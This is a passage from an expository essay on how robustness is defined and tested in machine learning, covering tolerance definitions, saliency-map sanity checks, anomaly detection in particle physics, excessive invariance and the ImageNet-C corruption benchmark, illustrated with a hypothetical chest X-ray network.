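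The random seed can therefore be a modifier for accuracy, but not the other way round. The loss function can be a modifier for nearly everything, because developers choose it at the start. Freiesleben and Grote say that modifiers from this first step have received little or no research, and that their influence is extremely hard to evaluate.

The rule needs some care when a model's predictions change its deployment data, because a prediction normally comes after the data it is based on. Freiesleben and Grote describe a network that predicts COVID-19 and helps a hospital decide whom to treat first. High-risk patients, or people who distrust algorithms, may start to avoid the hospital, so its patients then differ from those the network was trained for. Adding dates solves the problem, since predictions made in January come before the patients who arrive in March. The January predictions can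 therefore be a modifier for the accuracy in March.

### Four claims in the same form

The definition can express all four of the earlier statements about the X-ray network. The numbers in the table are only illustrations.

| Part | Adversarial change | New hospital | New seed | Brighter image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target *T* | Label of one image | Accuracy | Accuracy | Heat map |
| Modifier *M* | Input | Deployment data | Random seed | Input |
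| Domain *D_M* | The perturbation set *U*(*x*) | Six named hospitals | Ten listed seeds | Brightening by up to 2 percent |
| Distance *d_T* | 0 if the labels match, 1 if not | Drop in percentage points | Difference in percentage points | Share of the 100 most influential pixels that are new |
| Tolerance *α_T* | 0 | 2 points | 1 point | 10 percent |

Substituting the entries in the adversarial column into the formula gives the condition for local robustness, because a distance of at most 0 means the two labels are equal.

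Freiesleben and Grote fill in this column differently. They take performance in deployment as the target and treat an attack as a harmful change to the deployment data. In the earlier example, the network was right on 90 of 100 X-rays without an attack and on 70 under the worst allowed changes. The target drops by 20 points, so the network is robust to these attacks at a tolerance of 25 points but not at 10. They also count tampering with the training data as adversarial, which places the modifier much earlier in the pipeline.

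In the new-hospital example, the intervention is to use the network, with its weights unchanged, on another hospital's patients. If accuracy is 92 percent at the home hospital and between 90.5 and 93 percent at the six others, the largest drop is 1.5 points and the claim holds. Accuracy of 70 percent at a seventh hospital would not refute the claim, because that hospital is outside the domain.

To try a new seed, the engineers must train the network again with everything else unchanged, so the claim is about their training method as well as the finished network. It also depends on which network they deployed. Suppose the ten seeds give accuracies from 91 to 93 percent. If the deployed network has 92 percent accuracy, no seed changes accuracy by more than one point and the claim holds. If the deployed network has 91 percent, the same ten seeds refute the claim, because one result is two points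 away. This is consistent with Freiesleben and Grote's statement that robustness is relative to an initial state of the model. To keep the claim from depending on which network they happened to deploy, the engineers could require that no two results differ by more than a set amount.

In the earlier example of the brighter image, the marked region moved from the lung to the collarbone. All 100 marked pixels are new, so the distance is 100 percent and the explanation is not robust.

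Schuster and Boge propose a related condition for methods that explain networks, and they point out its similarity to the tolerance definition:

if *d*′(*z*₁, *z*₂) < *ε*, then *d*(*X*(*z*₁), *X*(*z*₂)) < *δ*

Each *z* is an input together with the network's output for it, and *X*(*z*) is the explanation of that pair. The distance *d*′ compares pairs, *d* compares explanations, and *ε* and *δ* are limits that depend on convention. Because each pair includes the output, a faint change to the input that flips the diagnosis makes the two pairs dissimilar, provided that *d*′ gives enough weight to the output. Their explanations may then differ. The entries in the table would require nearly the same heat map for "pneumonia" and "clear", which would hide the flip from the radiologist. A user of the tolerance definition can avoid this by restricting the domain to changes that leave the output almost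 unchanged.

### Does a common form show a common phenomenon?

Freiesleben and Grote consider three possible reasons why researchers use "robustness" in so many ways. Researchers may want robustness for different purposes. A maker of self-driving cars worries about attacks, while an epidemiologist who predicts the spread of a virus worries that people will respond to the prediction. The word may also be a vague umbrella term for things that share no structure. Or it may be dispensable, because other concepts such as generalization already serve the same purpose. Freiesleben and Grote accept that purposes differ and argue at length against dispensing with the word. They also mention, but don't pursue, the sociological explanation that machine learning conferences reward work on narrow applied problems more than overarching theory.

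They argue against the umbrella view on the grounds that one definition captures a wide variety of existing uses, but a loose enough form will fit almost anything. For example, the height of a bridge is robust to traffic if no permitted load lowers it by more than three centimeters. This claim has a target, a modifier, a domain, a distance and a tolerance, but that is not evidence that bridges and X-ray networks share a hidden property. Within machine learning, a tolerance of 100 percentage points makes every network's accuracy robust to everything. We therefore learn little from the fact that a claim fits the form until we look at what it specifies for each part.

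Common causes, or remedies that work for all the failures, would be better evidence of a common phenomenon. The causes that Freiesleben and Grote describe are rather different. A network learns a shortcut when its training data contain an accidental pattern. For instance, if most of the COVID-19 patients in the sample are women, the network may start to rely on the shape of the pelvis. According to the dominant account of adversarial examples, networks use every predictive pattern in the data, including patterns that people can't make out. The loan model failed because people changed their behavior.

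Different kinds of robustness share some remedies. Training on altered copies of the images improves accuracy on new data from the same source and can prepare a network for some distribution shifts. One form of it, adversarial training, also defends against attacks, though the common defenses tend to work only against certain attacks.

Tibo and colleagues found somewhat conflicting results in the literature on whether robustness to adversarial examples and robustness to distribution shifts go together. They attribute such disagreements less to theory or data than to different ideas of what robustness should capture. This supports adopting a common vocabulary, as Freiesleben and Grote set out to provide, but it does not show that the cases the vocabulary covers have any deeper connection. Those cases do share a form, so the umbrella view is wrong if it denies any shared structure. It may still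 be right that a network's success in one case is little evidence of how it will do in the others.

The form is still useful because it requires a claim to include a domain. It also prevents two laboratories from arguing about whether a model is "robust" when one is referring to its labels under attack and the other to its accuracy after retraining.

### Is robustness always causal?

One objection to describing a trained network in causal terms is that, with fixed weights, it is a mathematical function from images to numbers, and it sounds odd to say that 7 causes 49 when someone squares it. Freiesleben and Grote anticipate this objection and reply that people run models on physical machines, so a tester experiments on a physical system and does more than analyze a function. They also argue that a purely functional relationship can still be described causally, even if this means "taking a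 sledgehammer to crack a nut". Where causal dependencies go beyond the function, they consider a causal analysis the only one that makes sense.

Schuster and Boge acknowledge the point about physical computers but object that researchers can also study models in the abstract. The link between modifier and target may then be a deduction from assumptions to a result. They find it strange to say that changing an assumption "causes" the result to change.

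Levins's fragile theorem about population growth illustrates their objection. A biologist can show with algebra that losses to predators may reverse its conclusion, without running a simulation or an experiment on animals. Some claims about neural networks can also be proved with algebra alone. For example, the proof that no change below 0.05 per input can flip the linear classifier in the last section uses only the classifier's weights and score, so it holds even if nobody runs the classifier.

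The reply that models are physically implemented does not fully answer this. A causal process takes place whenever a computer evaluates a network, but it does not follow that every robustness claim is about that process. An abacus physically carries out additions, yet 2 + 3 = 5 is not a fact about abacuses. The reply is more convincing where a machine's results differ from the exact mathematics. Computers round numbers, and the order in which they add them can change the last digits, so a score extremely close to zero may come out positive on one machine and negative on another. Freiesleben and Grote cite an earlier paper by Boge for the claim that models run on physical systems, so both sides accept this premise and disagree only about what follows from it.

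The dispute affects some claims much more than others. For the adversarial claim, setting the input to *x*′ and substituting *x*′ into the function give the same label, apart from rounding. The portable scanner claim needs the causal reading, because only an intervention separates the effect of the scanner from that of the patients. The same formula works for both claims if we read do(*M* = *m*) as substitution when the relation is purely mathematical, and as an intervention when other things in the world may change along with the modifier.

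### When accuracy goes up

Suppose the X-ray network is right for 85 percent of patients at its original hospital and 95 percent at a new one, and the tolerance is five points. A distance in mathematics is normally symmetric, so a ten-point rise counts as much as a ten-point drop. The target has moved by more than the tolerance, and the network is therefore not robust to the new hospital. The definition in words leads to the same result, because it limits any change in the target, including an improvement. Freiesleben and Grote presumably don't intend this, since the failures of performance they describe are drops.

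A one-sided measure solves the problem:

*d*(before, after) = max(0, before − after)

The rise from 85 to 95 now counts as 0, while a fall from 95 to 85 counts as 10. This measure isn't strictly a mathematical distance, but the formula works with it. The difference *r* that Zhang and colleagues use has a similar effect when combined with a tolerance. For the new hospital, *r* is 0.85 − 0.95 = −0.10, which is below any tolerance of zero or more.

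Freiesleben and Grote refer to changes in performance, but Ben Braiek and Khomh write "degrade", so under their definition an improvement can't count against a model. But they also say performance must not fall "below" the tolerance level, which creates a new difficulty by making the tolerance a minimum level of performance instead of a limit on change. If the level is 80 percent, a network that falls from 95 to 81 percent is robust, but one that falls from 81 to 79 percent is not. If the drop were instead limited to five percentage points, only the second network would be robust.

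Ben Braiek and Khomh also repeat the remark that a clinical model needs a lower tolerance than an email filter. This makes sense if the tolerance limits the change in performance, but if it is a minimum level of performance, a lower tolerance would let the clinical model perform worse than the filter. Anyone using their definition should therefore specify both the largest acceptable drop in accuracy and the lowest acceptable accuracy.

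One of the scores they present also penalizes improvements. The score is accuracy on the altered data divided by accuracy on the original data, and they regard a model as more robust the closer its score is to one. A rise from 85 to 95 percent gives 1.12, while a fall from 85 to 80 percent gives 0.94. Since 0.94 is closer to one, the model whose accuracy fell is rated as more robust.

The word "degrade" also applies only to a target that can get better or worse, as accuracy can. A heat map usually doesn't qualify, because we could call a changed heat map worse only if we knew the correct explanation, and Schuster and Boge stress that this ground truth is typically missing. Ben Braiek and Khomh avoid this problem only because they restrict the target to predictive performance. For explanations, a symmetric distance remains the natural choice.

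Even for accuracy, an auditor may sometimes want to count rises as well as drops. Freiesleben and Grote mention that a network might rely on doctors' handwritten notes on X-rays. If doctors in the new hospital write on more of their images, accuracy may rise to 95 percent and then collapse when they stop. A symmetric distance would register the unexpected rise, but a one-sided measure that counts only drops would not.

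### What the insensitivity definition leaves to context

The list of modifiers in the insensitivity definition works well as a checklist. Someone who hears that a network is robust can ask which of these the claim covers: input, architecture, overall design, training regimen and test conditions. Test conditions are easy to forget. Freiesleben and Grote's pipeline includes test data but has no separate step for the scoring rule or the software used to examine the finished model, although a user could add one.

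The definition is less useful for specifying the rest of a claim. "Certain kinds of changes" implies that the domain has limits but doesn't specify them. Insensitivity "of a model" could refer to its accuracy, its individual labels or the explanations of its outputs. The definition includes no distance function or tolerance, and a literal reading of "insensitivity" would allow no change at all, a standard few retrained networks could meet. Boge, Krämer and Zeitnitz leave these details to the specific context.

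Freiesleben and Grote also think that the right domain, distance and tolerance depend on context, so their definition leaves these choices to the person making the claim but requires that person to state them. Suppose engineers build the X-ray network with 50, 100 and 150 layers and get accuracies of 92, 91 and 88 percent. One engineer calls the result insensitive to architecture because a drop of up to five points seems harmless to her. A colleague who would accept only two points disagrees. Both use the insensitivity definition correctly, yet they reach different conclusions about whether the network is robust. Under the tolerance definition, they would have to write "five points" and "two points", which would make it clear that they disagree only about how large a drop in accuracy the hospital should accept.

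## Choosing what must stay stable and what it must still respond to

Anyone who writes a robustness claim under the tolerance definition first has to choose the target. Most claims concern a model's overall performance, its individual predictions or the explanations of its outputs. One of these can stay stable while another changes, and they matter to different people.

### Performance, predictions and explanations

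A hospital manager considering buying the X-ray network needs stable overall performance because she has thousands of patients in mind. A patient cares about his own result, and he will expect the same diagnosis if the hospital updates the software between two readings of the same image. The radiologist who can overrule the network needs a heat map she can rely on, and so does an engineer who suspects that the network has learned to look for the metal marker beside bedridden patients. Schuster and Boge add that an engineer debugging a model needs more detail than a user who is only deciding whether to trust one prediction.

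Stable predictions guarantee stable accuracy on the same patients. If an update changes the label for 3 patients in 100, accuracy can move by at most three percentage points. Stable accuracy guarantees much less. Suppose two versions of the network can answer only "pneumonia" or "clear", and each is right on 900 of 1,000 patients. They disagree about a patient exactly when one version is right and the other wrong. If both are wrong about the same *k* patients, each makes another 100 − *k* errors alone, so the number of disagreements is

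(100 − *k*) + (100 − *k*) = 200 − 2*k*

Suppose two versions of a binary classifier are tested on the same 1,000 patients and each makes 100 errors. If they make the same errors, they never disagree. If they share no errors, they disagree on 200 patients. If their errors are independent, they share about 10 and disagree on about 180. Accuracy is 90 percent in all three cases, so a tester who wants to know whether individual predictions change between versions has to count the changed labels.

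Some changed labels are corrections. If an update corrects 60 errors and introduces 60 new ones, 120 patients get a different diagnosis, but only 60 of them are worse off. A claim that no label may change would rule out the corrections as well as the new errors. For software updates, it often makes more sense to limit the number of patients whose correct diagnosis becomes wrong.

Explanations can differ even when every prediction is the same. Suppose two pixels, *x*₁ and *x*₂, have equal brightness in every image the hospital takes. One version of the network computes the score 2*x*₁ and another computes 2*x*₂. Their scores match on all of these images, but a map of how strongly the score depends on each pixel will mark only *x*₁ for the first version and only *x*₂ for the second. The maps should differ, because dirt on the scanner that covers *x*₁ would distort only the first version's score.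 Requiring identical maps would make at least one of them wrong.

### One method, many cases

Nobody has a correct heat map to compare the others with, so Schuster and Boge judge explanations by their consistency. They begin with a single method and call the property they require explanation method robustness. It has two conditions. The stability condition, which the previous section introduced, requires similar explanations for similar cases. The contrast condition requires different explanations for different cases. In the earlier notation, where *z* is an input with its output, *X*(*z*) its explanation, and *d*′ and *d* the distances between cases and between explanations, it is

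if *d*′(*z*₁, *z*₂) > *ε*′, then *d*(*X*(*z*₁), *X*(*z*₂)) > *δ*′

A method that draws the same pair of lungs for every patient satisfies the stability condition perfectly. Only the contrast condition rules it out.

Both conditions also have a global form, for methods that explain a whole network. Two networks, *f* and *f*′, replace the cases *z*₁ and *z*₂, and a distance *D* between the networks replaces *d*′. Two networks trained in very similar ways should then get similar explanations, and networks with quite different designs should presumably get different ones.

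The contrast condition is too strict as it stands. An elderly man and a young woman may have very different X-rays, yet the network may report pneumonia for both because of a shadow in the same place. Schuster and Boge accept that such cases can deserve the same explanation, and they offer a weaker version:

Pr[ *d*(*X*(*z*₁), *X*(*z*₂)) < *Δ* | *d*′(*z*₁, *z*₂) > *ε*′ ] < *λ*

Here Pr is a probability, *Δ* is the distance below which two explanations count as nearly the same, and *λ* is the largest acceptable share of such matches. If *Δ* is 10 percent and *λ* is 5 percent, fewer than one in twenty pairs of clearly different cases may have heat maps that differ by less than 10 percent.

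Some accurate explanations fail even the weaker version. In a linear classifier, the score changes with each pixel at a fixed rate, the pixel's weight. A map of these weights correctly describes the classifier as a whole, but it is the same for every patient, sick or healthy, so it fails the contrast condition completely. A radiologist who wants to know why a particular patient got a particular diagnosis needs a different method. The contrast condition is therefore best applied to explanations of single decisions or, in its global form, to explanations of whole networks.

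### Randomized networks and shifted pixels

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether heat maps react when the network changes. They replaced the learned weights of trained networks with random numbers and compared the maps for the same images before and after. A network with random weights has lost what it learned, so a map that depends on that learning should change a great deal. They randomized the layers cumulatively, starting at the output, and also one at a time with the others left intact. Their networks included Inception v3, which labels photographs from the ImageNet collection, and smaller networks that label handwritten digits or clothing.

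A further test used new networks trained on images with shuffled labels. These networks memorized more than 95 percent of the labels but did no better than guessing on new images. If a method gives the same map for such a network as for one trained on the correct labels, the map can't explain how images and labels are related.

The gradient, the simplest method tested, computes how fast the score changes with each pixel. Its maps changed substantially under both tests, as did those of GradCAM, which builds a coarser map from a late layer of the network. Guided BackProp, which discards negative values while tracing the gradient back through the network, gave practically the same map however many layers were randomized. So did Guided GradCAM, which multiplies the maps of GradCAM and Guided BackProp. With shuffled labels, the Guided BackProp map changed but still marked most of the digit, so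 an observer could have mistaken it for a sensible explanation.

Two other methods gave mixed results. Gradient × input multiplies each pixel's gradient by its brightness. Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along a path from a reference image to the actual image and multiplies it by the difference between the two. When Adebayo and colleagues kept the signs of the values in these maps, the correlation with the original map fell to zero almost as soon as they randomized the top layers. When they removed the signs, the maps remained similar to the originals, and the outline of a bird stayed visible after they randomized several blocks of layers. Much of this similarity comes from the multiplication. A black background pixel has the value 0, so its product is 0 whatever the gradient, and even random gradients leave the shape of a digit on an empty background.

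The gradient and GradCAM passed the tests, so the results are more mixed than Schuster and Boge's conclusion that most saliency maps, as researchers call these heat maps, violate the global contrast condition. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) repeated the tests with eight methods and found that every method that leaves the gradient unmodified as it passes back through the network reacts to random weights.

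Researchers still use the test, but passing it shows only that a map depends on the model's weights. The map can still be wrong. A program that turned the weights into a meaningless pattern of dots would also pass, because it would give a new picture for every set of weights. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the test to a new image classifier and found little similarity between the maps before and after randomization. It took this as a sign that the marked regions are the ones the model uses, which is a stronger conclusion than the test supports.

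Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, tested whether maps stay the same when nothing relevant changes. They trained a network on handwritten digits with pixel values between 0 and 1. They then subtracted 1 from every pixel, which moved the values to between −1 and 0, and made a second network whose first layer cancels this shift. If a unit in the first layer computes *w* · *x* + *b*₁ and the shift adds *m* to the input, the new constant is

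*b*₂ = *b*₁ − *w* · *m*

Both networks therefore give the same output for every digit, and both reach 98.3 percent accuracy.

An example with one pixel shows why some maps change anyway. The pixel's weight is 2, its value is 0.5 and the constant is 0, so the result is 1. After the shift, the value is −0.5 and the constant is 2, so the result is still 2 × (−0.5) + 2 = 1. The gradient is 2 both times, but gradient × input changes from 2 × 0.5 = 1 to 2 × (−0.5) = −1, so the map now shows the pixel as evidence against the answer instead of for it.

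In the experiment, the gradient and Guided BackProp gave identical maps for the two networks, but gradient × input did not. Integrated Gradients gave identical maps with a black image as its reference, but not with an image of zeros. With a checkerboard-shaped shift, it failed for all its reference images, and the checkerboard appeared in the heat map of a digit.

| Method | Map changes when the weights are random | Map stays the same after a constant shift |
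|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Yes | Yes |
| GradCAM | Yes | Not tested |
| Guided BackProp | No | Yes |
| Gradient × input | Signs change, outline remains | No |
| Integrated Gradients | Signs change, outline remains | Depends on the reference image and the shift |

Guided BackProp's maps hardly depend on the learned weights, so a radiologist could not use them to find out what the network learned. Someone who tests only for stability would miss this and think the method excellent.

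Schuster and Boge count the shift experiment as a violation of the stability condition, but only for a distance *d*′ that ignores overall brightness. Under an ordinary pixel-by-pixel distance, an image and its shifted copy are far apart, so the condition doesn't apply to them. The failure with a reference of zeros also has a fairly innocent explanation. Zero means black in the original coding and white in the shifted one, so the two maps show different comparisons, the first between the digit and a black image and the second between the digit and a white one. The checkerboard is more worrying because it is of no use to someone asking about the digit.

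### Several methods, one case

Schuster and Boge's other criterion, explanatory robustness, compares methods with each other. Methods with the same explanatory goal should give the same explanation for the same case. If *X* comes from one method and *X̂* from another, this agreement condition is

*d*(*X*(*z*), *φ*(*X̂*(*z*))) < *τ*

where *τ* is a tolerance and *φ* converts one kind of explanation into the other, for example a list of numbers into a heat map. A contrast condition accompanies it:

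if *d*′(*z*₁, *z*₂) > *γ*, then *d*(*X*(*z*₁), *φ*(*X̂*(*z*₂))) > *τ*′

So one method's explanation of one patient should not match the other method's explanation of a very different patient. This contrast condition guards against methods that agree for the wrong reason. Gradient × input and Integrated Gradients could both outline the ribs of every patient, because both multiply by the image. Their agreement would be what Wimsatt called illusory robustness. As with single methods, Schuster and Boge allow a weaker, probabilistic version of the condition, and a global form for explanations of whole networks.

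The contrast condition between methods often needs no separate test. If *d* is a metric, contrast between two methods follows from contrast within one of them and close agreement between the two. For example, suppose method A's heat maps for two patients differ by more than 60 percent, and method B's map for the second patient is within 10 percent of method A's map for that patient. Then method A's map for the first patient and method B's map for the second must differ by more than 60 − 10 = 50 percent.

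Getting different explanation methods to agree is hard. Schuster and Boge cite work by Neely and colleagues (2021) in which explanations from methods like LIME and SHAP, two of the most popular, rarely agreed. LIME fits a simple model to the network's outputs for slightly altered copies of one input. SHAP divides the output among the input features, using a rule from game theory for sharing the proceeds of joint work.

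LIME and SHAP can disagree without either being wrong. Suppose a risk score is the larger of two findings, a shadow rated 3 and a fever rated 2, so the score is 3. Small changes in the shadow alter the score, but small changes in the fever do not. A method that looks only at small changes, as LIME can, therefore gives all the weight to the shadow. SHAP, with 0 as the value of a missing finding, averages each finding's contribution over the two orders in which the findings can be added. The shadow adds 3 if it comes first and 1 if it comes second, an average of 2. The fever adds 2 if it comes first and 0 if it comes second, an average of 1. SHAP therefore attributes a third of the score to the fever, while LIME can give it no weight.

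Schuster and Boge anticipate part of this problem by comparing only methods with the same goal. But their example goals, such as explaining an individual decision, are too broad to exclude the case of the shadow and the fever. A tester would have to ask a more exact question, such as "which small change would alter this score?", before disagreement between two methods could count against either.

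Schuster and Boge count a comparison between explanation methods only after each method has been shown to be robust by itself. They acknowledge that a consistent explanation can still be wrong. The studies they cite show that inconsistent explanations deserve less trust. It is still an open question whether consistent ones are usually right, and they suggest settling it with benchmarks for which researchers know the correct explanation.

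### Detectors that must notice something new

Networks that look for anomalies also have to respond to change. At the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, physicists search collisions for signs of unknown particles. Suppose one collision in 10,000 is anomalous. A detector that labels every collision "normal" is insensitive to every change in its input and is 99.99 percent accurate, but it never finds an anomaly. A better target is the share of anomalies the detector finds at a given false-alarm rate. This share should stay stable across different kinds of anomaly, which requires the detector's output to respond to each kind.

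Boge, Krämer and Zeitnitz doubt that a detector can achieve this without help from theory. Boge and de Regt set out the argument in *Machine Learning Discoveries and Scientific Understanding in Particle Physics*. It concerns autoencoders, networks that compress an image into a few numbers and then try to rebuild it. Physicists train an autoencoder only on images of jets that known physics can explain. Jets are the cone-shaped sprays of particles that quarks produce. If the network later rebuilds an image badly, that image may contain something new. The compression is essential because a network with enough capacity would copy every image, including unfamiliar ones. The method is appealing because nobody has to specify beforehand what the new particle might look like.

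Early tests on simulated data went well. Farina and colleagues (2020) treated jets from top quarks as the anomaly and more common jets as the familiar background. Their autoencoder could pick out the top jets even when they made up as much as 10 percent of its training images. Finke and colleagues (2021) swapped the roles. They trained an autoencoder on top jets and tested it on finding the common ones, and it did "worse than picking anomalies randomly".

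The reason seems to be that top jets are more complex. An autoencoder that could store only three bright pixels would rebuild a simple jet with three bright pixels perfectly, but miss five pixels of a jet with eight. The larger error would make complex jets detectable as anomalies, but if the simple jets were the anomalies, they would have the smallest error and look the most normal. Training can reduce the error on complex jets somewhat, but it doesn't remove the storage limit. The first detector's apparent success may have come from measuring complexity, which happened to coincide with novelty.

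Finke and colleagues tried remedies that require no knowledge of the anomaly, such as smearing out bright pixels, with little success. Fraser and colleagues (2022) varied the training loss and the measure used to score anomalies. They found that different combinations worked best for different backgrounds and anomalies, and concluded that nobody can optimize such a detector without some model of the signal in mind.

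Boge and de Regt infer a trade-off between robustness and independence from theory. Designers of an anomaly detector must choose a loss, a degree of compression and an anomaly score. Each choice favors some signals over others, so a detector built without expectations about the signal will find some anomalies and miss others. To choose well for a particular signal, designers need an idea of what it looks like, and that idea comes from theory.

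The simulations support this for autoencoders and a few kinds of jet, but do not prove it for every possible detector. Boge and de Regt suspect that less popular methods have the same problem, and say it remains to be seen whether physicists will find a way around it. The theory required may also be modest. A physicist who expects only that new jets will be more complex than familiar ones already has a reason to choose the design that worked for Farina and colleagues. That expectation is far less than a theory of a new particle, but the detector will fail if the expectation is wrong.

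### Answers that should have changed

Ordinary image classifiers can also be too insensitive. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes nuisance changes, which leave the correct label unchanged, from semantic changes, which alter it. In an ordinary adversarial example, a nuisance change changes the network's output. Jacobsen and colleagues studied the opposite error, in which the output stays the same despite a semantic change.

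Researchers built a network that can run backward. It turns an image into an equally long list of numbers, only a few of which determine its answer. They combined those few numbers from one photograph with the remaining numbers from another, then ran the network backward. The resulting image looked like the second photograph, yet the network gave it exactly the same probabilities for all 1,000 ImageNet classes as it gave the first photograph. The network's error rate on ImageNet was similar to that of several standard networks, so it wasn't unusually weak. The researchers found the same fault when they searched for such images in ResNet-152, a standard network, although the outputs matched only approximately.

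Another experiment by Jacobsen and colleagues suggests how the fault arises. They added one pixel to each training image of a handwritten digit, and the pixel's position indicated which digit it was. A standard network learned to classify these images without error, but when the pixel was removed, the network misclassified 73.8 percent of the digits. The usual loss rewards correct answers, and once the pixel was enough to produce them, training no longer pushed the network to use the digit's shape. An X-ray network that relies on a metal marker would ignore the lungs for the same reason.

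To address this, they trained a second classifier to guess the digit from the ignored numbers and penalized the main network whenever the second classifier guessed correctly. In the reversible network, this reduced the error on images without the pixel from 57.1 to 34.7 percent.

Jacobsen and colleagues set no limit on the size of a change. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, asked whether the fault also occurs within the small perturbation sets of the adversarial definition. Write *O*(*x*) for the label that people give to an image and *r* for the limit on the change. The altered image *x*\* shows excessive invariance if the network was right about *x* and

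*h*(*x*\*) = *h*(*x*), but *O*(*x*\*) ≠ *O*(*x*), with ‖*x*\* − *x*‖ ≤ *r*

They also require that people can still recognize a definite class in *x*\*, so an unreadable smudge doesn't count. In one of their examples, changing 20 pixels turns a handwritten 3 into a 5, but overly invariant networks still classify it as a 3.

For each image *x* there is a smallest change that gives it a different correct label. If *r* is larger than this change, a network that is locally robust at *x* must give a wrong answer somewhere in the set, because its answer has to be the same throughout. If *r* is smaller, the network may still react to harmless changes just outside the set. No value of *r* avoids both problems if the norm poorly reflects changes in what an image shows, as is usually the case. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple, a change with an L2 norm of 19.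 Random noise of the same size left the goldfinch easy to recognize.

A better distance measure would solve the problem, but it would be as hard to construct as a perfect classifier. Suppose a distance always placed two images of the same class closer together than two images of different classes. One labeled image from each class would then be enough to classify every new image correctly, by giving it the label of the nearest one.

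To measure the effect, Tramèr and colleagues altered 100 handwritten digits for each norm they studied and asked people to label the results. They counted an alteration as successful if at least about 70 percent of labelers agreed on a new digit. When no pixel could change by more than 40 percent of its range (an L-infinity limit of 0.4), 37 percent of the automatic alterations and 88 percent of those made by hand succeeded.

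One network tested on the altered digits came with a proof that, for 87 percent of the original test images, no change within the limit used for these alterations could move it away from the correct original label. The network agreed with people on 60 percent of the automatically altered digits and only 12 percent of those altered by hand. The proof was sound, but it guaranteed the original label even when people saw the altered image as a different digit.

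A limit of 0.4 lets an adversary turn black strokes and white paper into two similar shades of gray, and at 0.5 every image could become the same uniform gray. The limit of 8/255 on the RobustBench leaderboard leaves far less room to change what a photograph shows, so the 12 percent figure is weak evidence about the models ranked there. But the effect does not depend entirely on large limits. Tramèr and colleagues report that even networks trained to withstand changes below 0.1 were more prone to this error than undefended ones. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) had already reported the same pattern in classifiers trained for this kind of robustness.

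### Writing both lists into the claim

A robustness claim should therefore name the changes that the target must ignore and the changes that it must register. Call these lists *I* and *R*. The list *I* takes the place of the domain in the tolerance definition, and *R* adds a second condition:

for all *m* in *R*: *d_T*(*T*, *T* | do(*M* = *m*)) ≥ *β_T*

where *β_T* is the smallest reaction that counts and is larger than the tolerance *α_T*. No change may be on both lists. For a classifier, this means restricting *I* to changes that leave the correct label as it was, which the guarantee for the handwritten digits failed to do. The restriction has a price, because somebody has to look at altered images and decide what they show. Changes on neither list remain outside the claim.

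The lists depend on the target. These are possible entries:

| Target | Must ignore | Must register |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis for one patient | Slight brightening of the image | A new shadow that two radiologists identify as pneumonia |
| Accuracy on equal numbers of sick and healthy patients | A change of scanner | Blacked-out lungs, which should reduce accuracy to about 50 percent |
| Heat map | A constant shift that the network cancels | Random weights in place of the learned ones |
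| Score of an anomaly detector | Ordinary detector noise | Simulated jets of several named kinds |

The test with blacked-out lungs is useful because it is easy to run. If the network is still right for 85 percent of patients when their lungs are blacked out, it must be using something else in the image, and its stable accuracy in other tests is no reason to trust it.

A complete claim about single diagnoses might read: "When a technician brightens an image by up to 2 percent, the network's diagnosis stays the same for at least 99 of 100 patients. When a technician takes the images of 100 healthy patients whom the network labels 'clear' and adds a shadow that two radiologists identify as pneumonia, the diagnosis changes to 'pneumonia' for at least 90 of them." The claim needs both sentences because a network that always answers "clear" would satisfy the first but not the second.

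## Testing against changes in inputs and test conditions

After choosing a target, engineers have to decide what to change. The least demanding tests keep the trained network fixed and change its inputs or the test conditions, such as the damage to an image, the hospital it comes from or the layout of a question. These tests require no retraining, so even an outsider who has never seen the training data can run them.

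### Artificial damage to images

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, a benchmark that tests networks against the kinds of damage photographs suffer without any adversary. It uses programs to damage the ImageNet validation images in 15 ways: three kinds of noise, four kinds of blur, four effects of weather and light (such as fog) and four digital faults (such as heavy JPEG compression). Each type has five levels of severity, so every image has 75 damaged versions.

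Researchers are not supposed to train networks on these corruptions, and those who do should say so. Earlier work found that training on one type of blur did not prepare a network for other types, so a network trained on the benchmark's fog might do well on that fog but fail in other bad weather.

To score a network, a tester measures its error rate *E* at each severity *s* of a corruption *c*, adds up the five rates and divides by the same sum for AlexNet, an early image classifier:

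CE*_c* = (*E*₁,*_c* + … + *E*₅,*_c*) / (the same sum for AlexNet)

The corruption error for each type of corruption is the tested network's error rate divided by a reference network's. Dividing puts easy and hard corruptions on one scale, which is necessary because fog usually hides more of an object than a change in brightness does. The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average over all 15 types. The relative corruption error first subtracts each network's error rate on undamaged images from its error rates on corrupted ones.

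The plain and relative versions of the corruption error can lead to opposite conclusions. Suppose a network mislabels 24 percent of the clean images and 36, 42, 50, 60 and 72 percent of the foggy ones, while AlexNet mislabels 44 percent of the clean images and 54, 62, 70, 78 and 86 percent of the foggy ones. The foggy error rates sum to 260 for the network and 350 for AlexNet, so the corruption error is 74 percent. Subtracting the clean error rate from each of the five foggy rates reduces the sums to 140 and 130, so the relative error is 108 percent. The network labels more foggy images correctly than AlexNet does, but fog raises its error rate more. The relative version is closer to the tolerance definition, which limits the change in the target, but the plain version gives a buyer a better idea of how many errors to expect.

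Hendrycks and Dietterich found much the same pattern in real networks:

| Network | Error on clean images | mCE | Corruption error, brightness | Corruption error, glass blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5% | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| VGG-19 | 27.6% | 88.9 | 68 | 98 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 76.7 | 57 | 89 |

ResNet-50 makes 55 percent as many errors as AlexNet on clean images but about 77 percent as many on damaged ones. By the relative measure, the newer networks were no more robust than AlexNet. These figures are too old to show how a current model performs on foggy images, but the scoring method still works for any classifier.

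A good mCE supports a claim about average performance across these 15 kinds of computer-made damage, weighted equally. A model can still do poorly on one kind, as ResNet-50's result for glass blur shows. Equal weights also suit few real applications. Snow never affects a hospital's scanner, so the engineers of the X-ray network would do better to write their own list, including detector noise, patient movement and wrong exposure at the strengths their technicians see.

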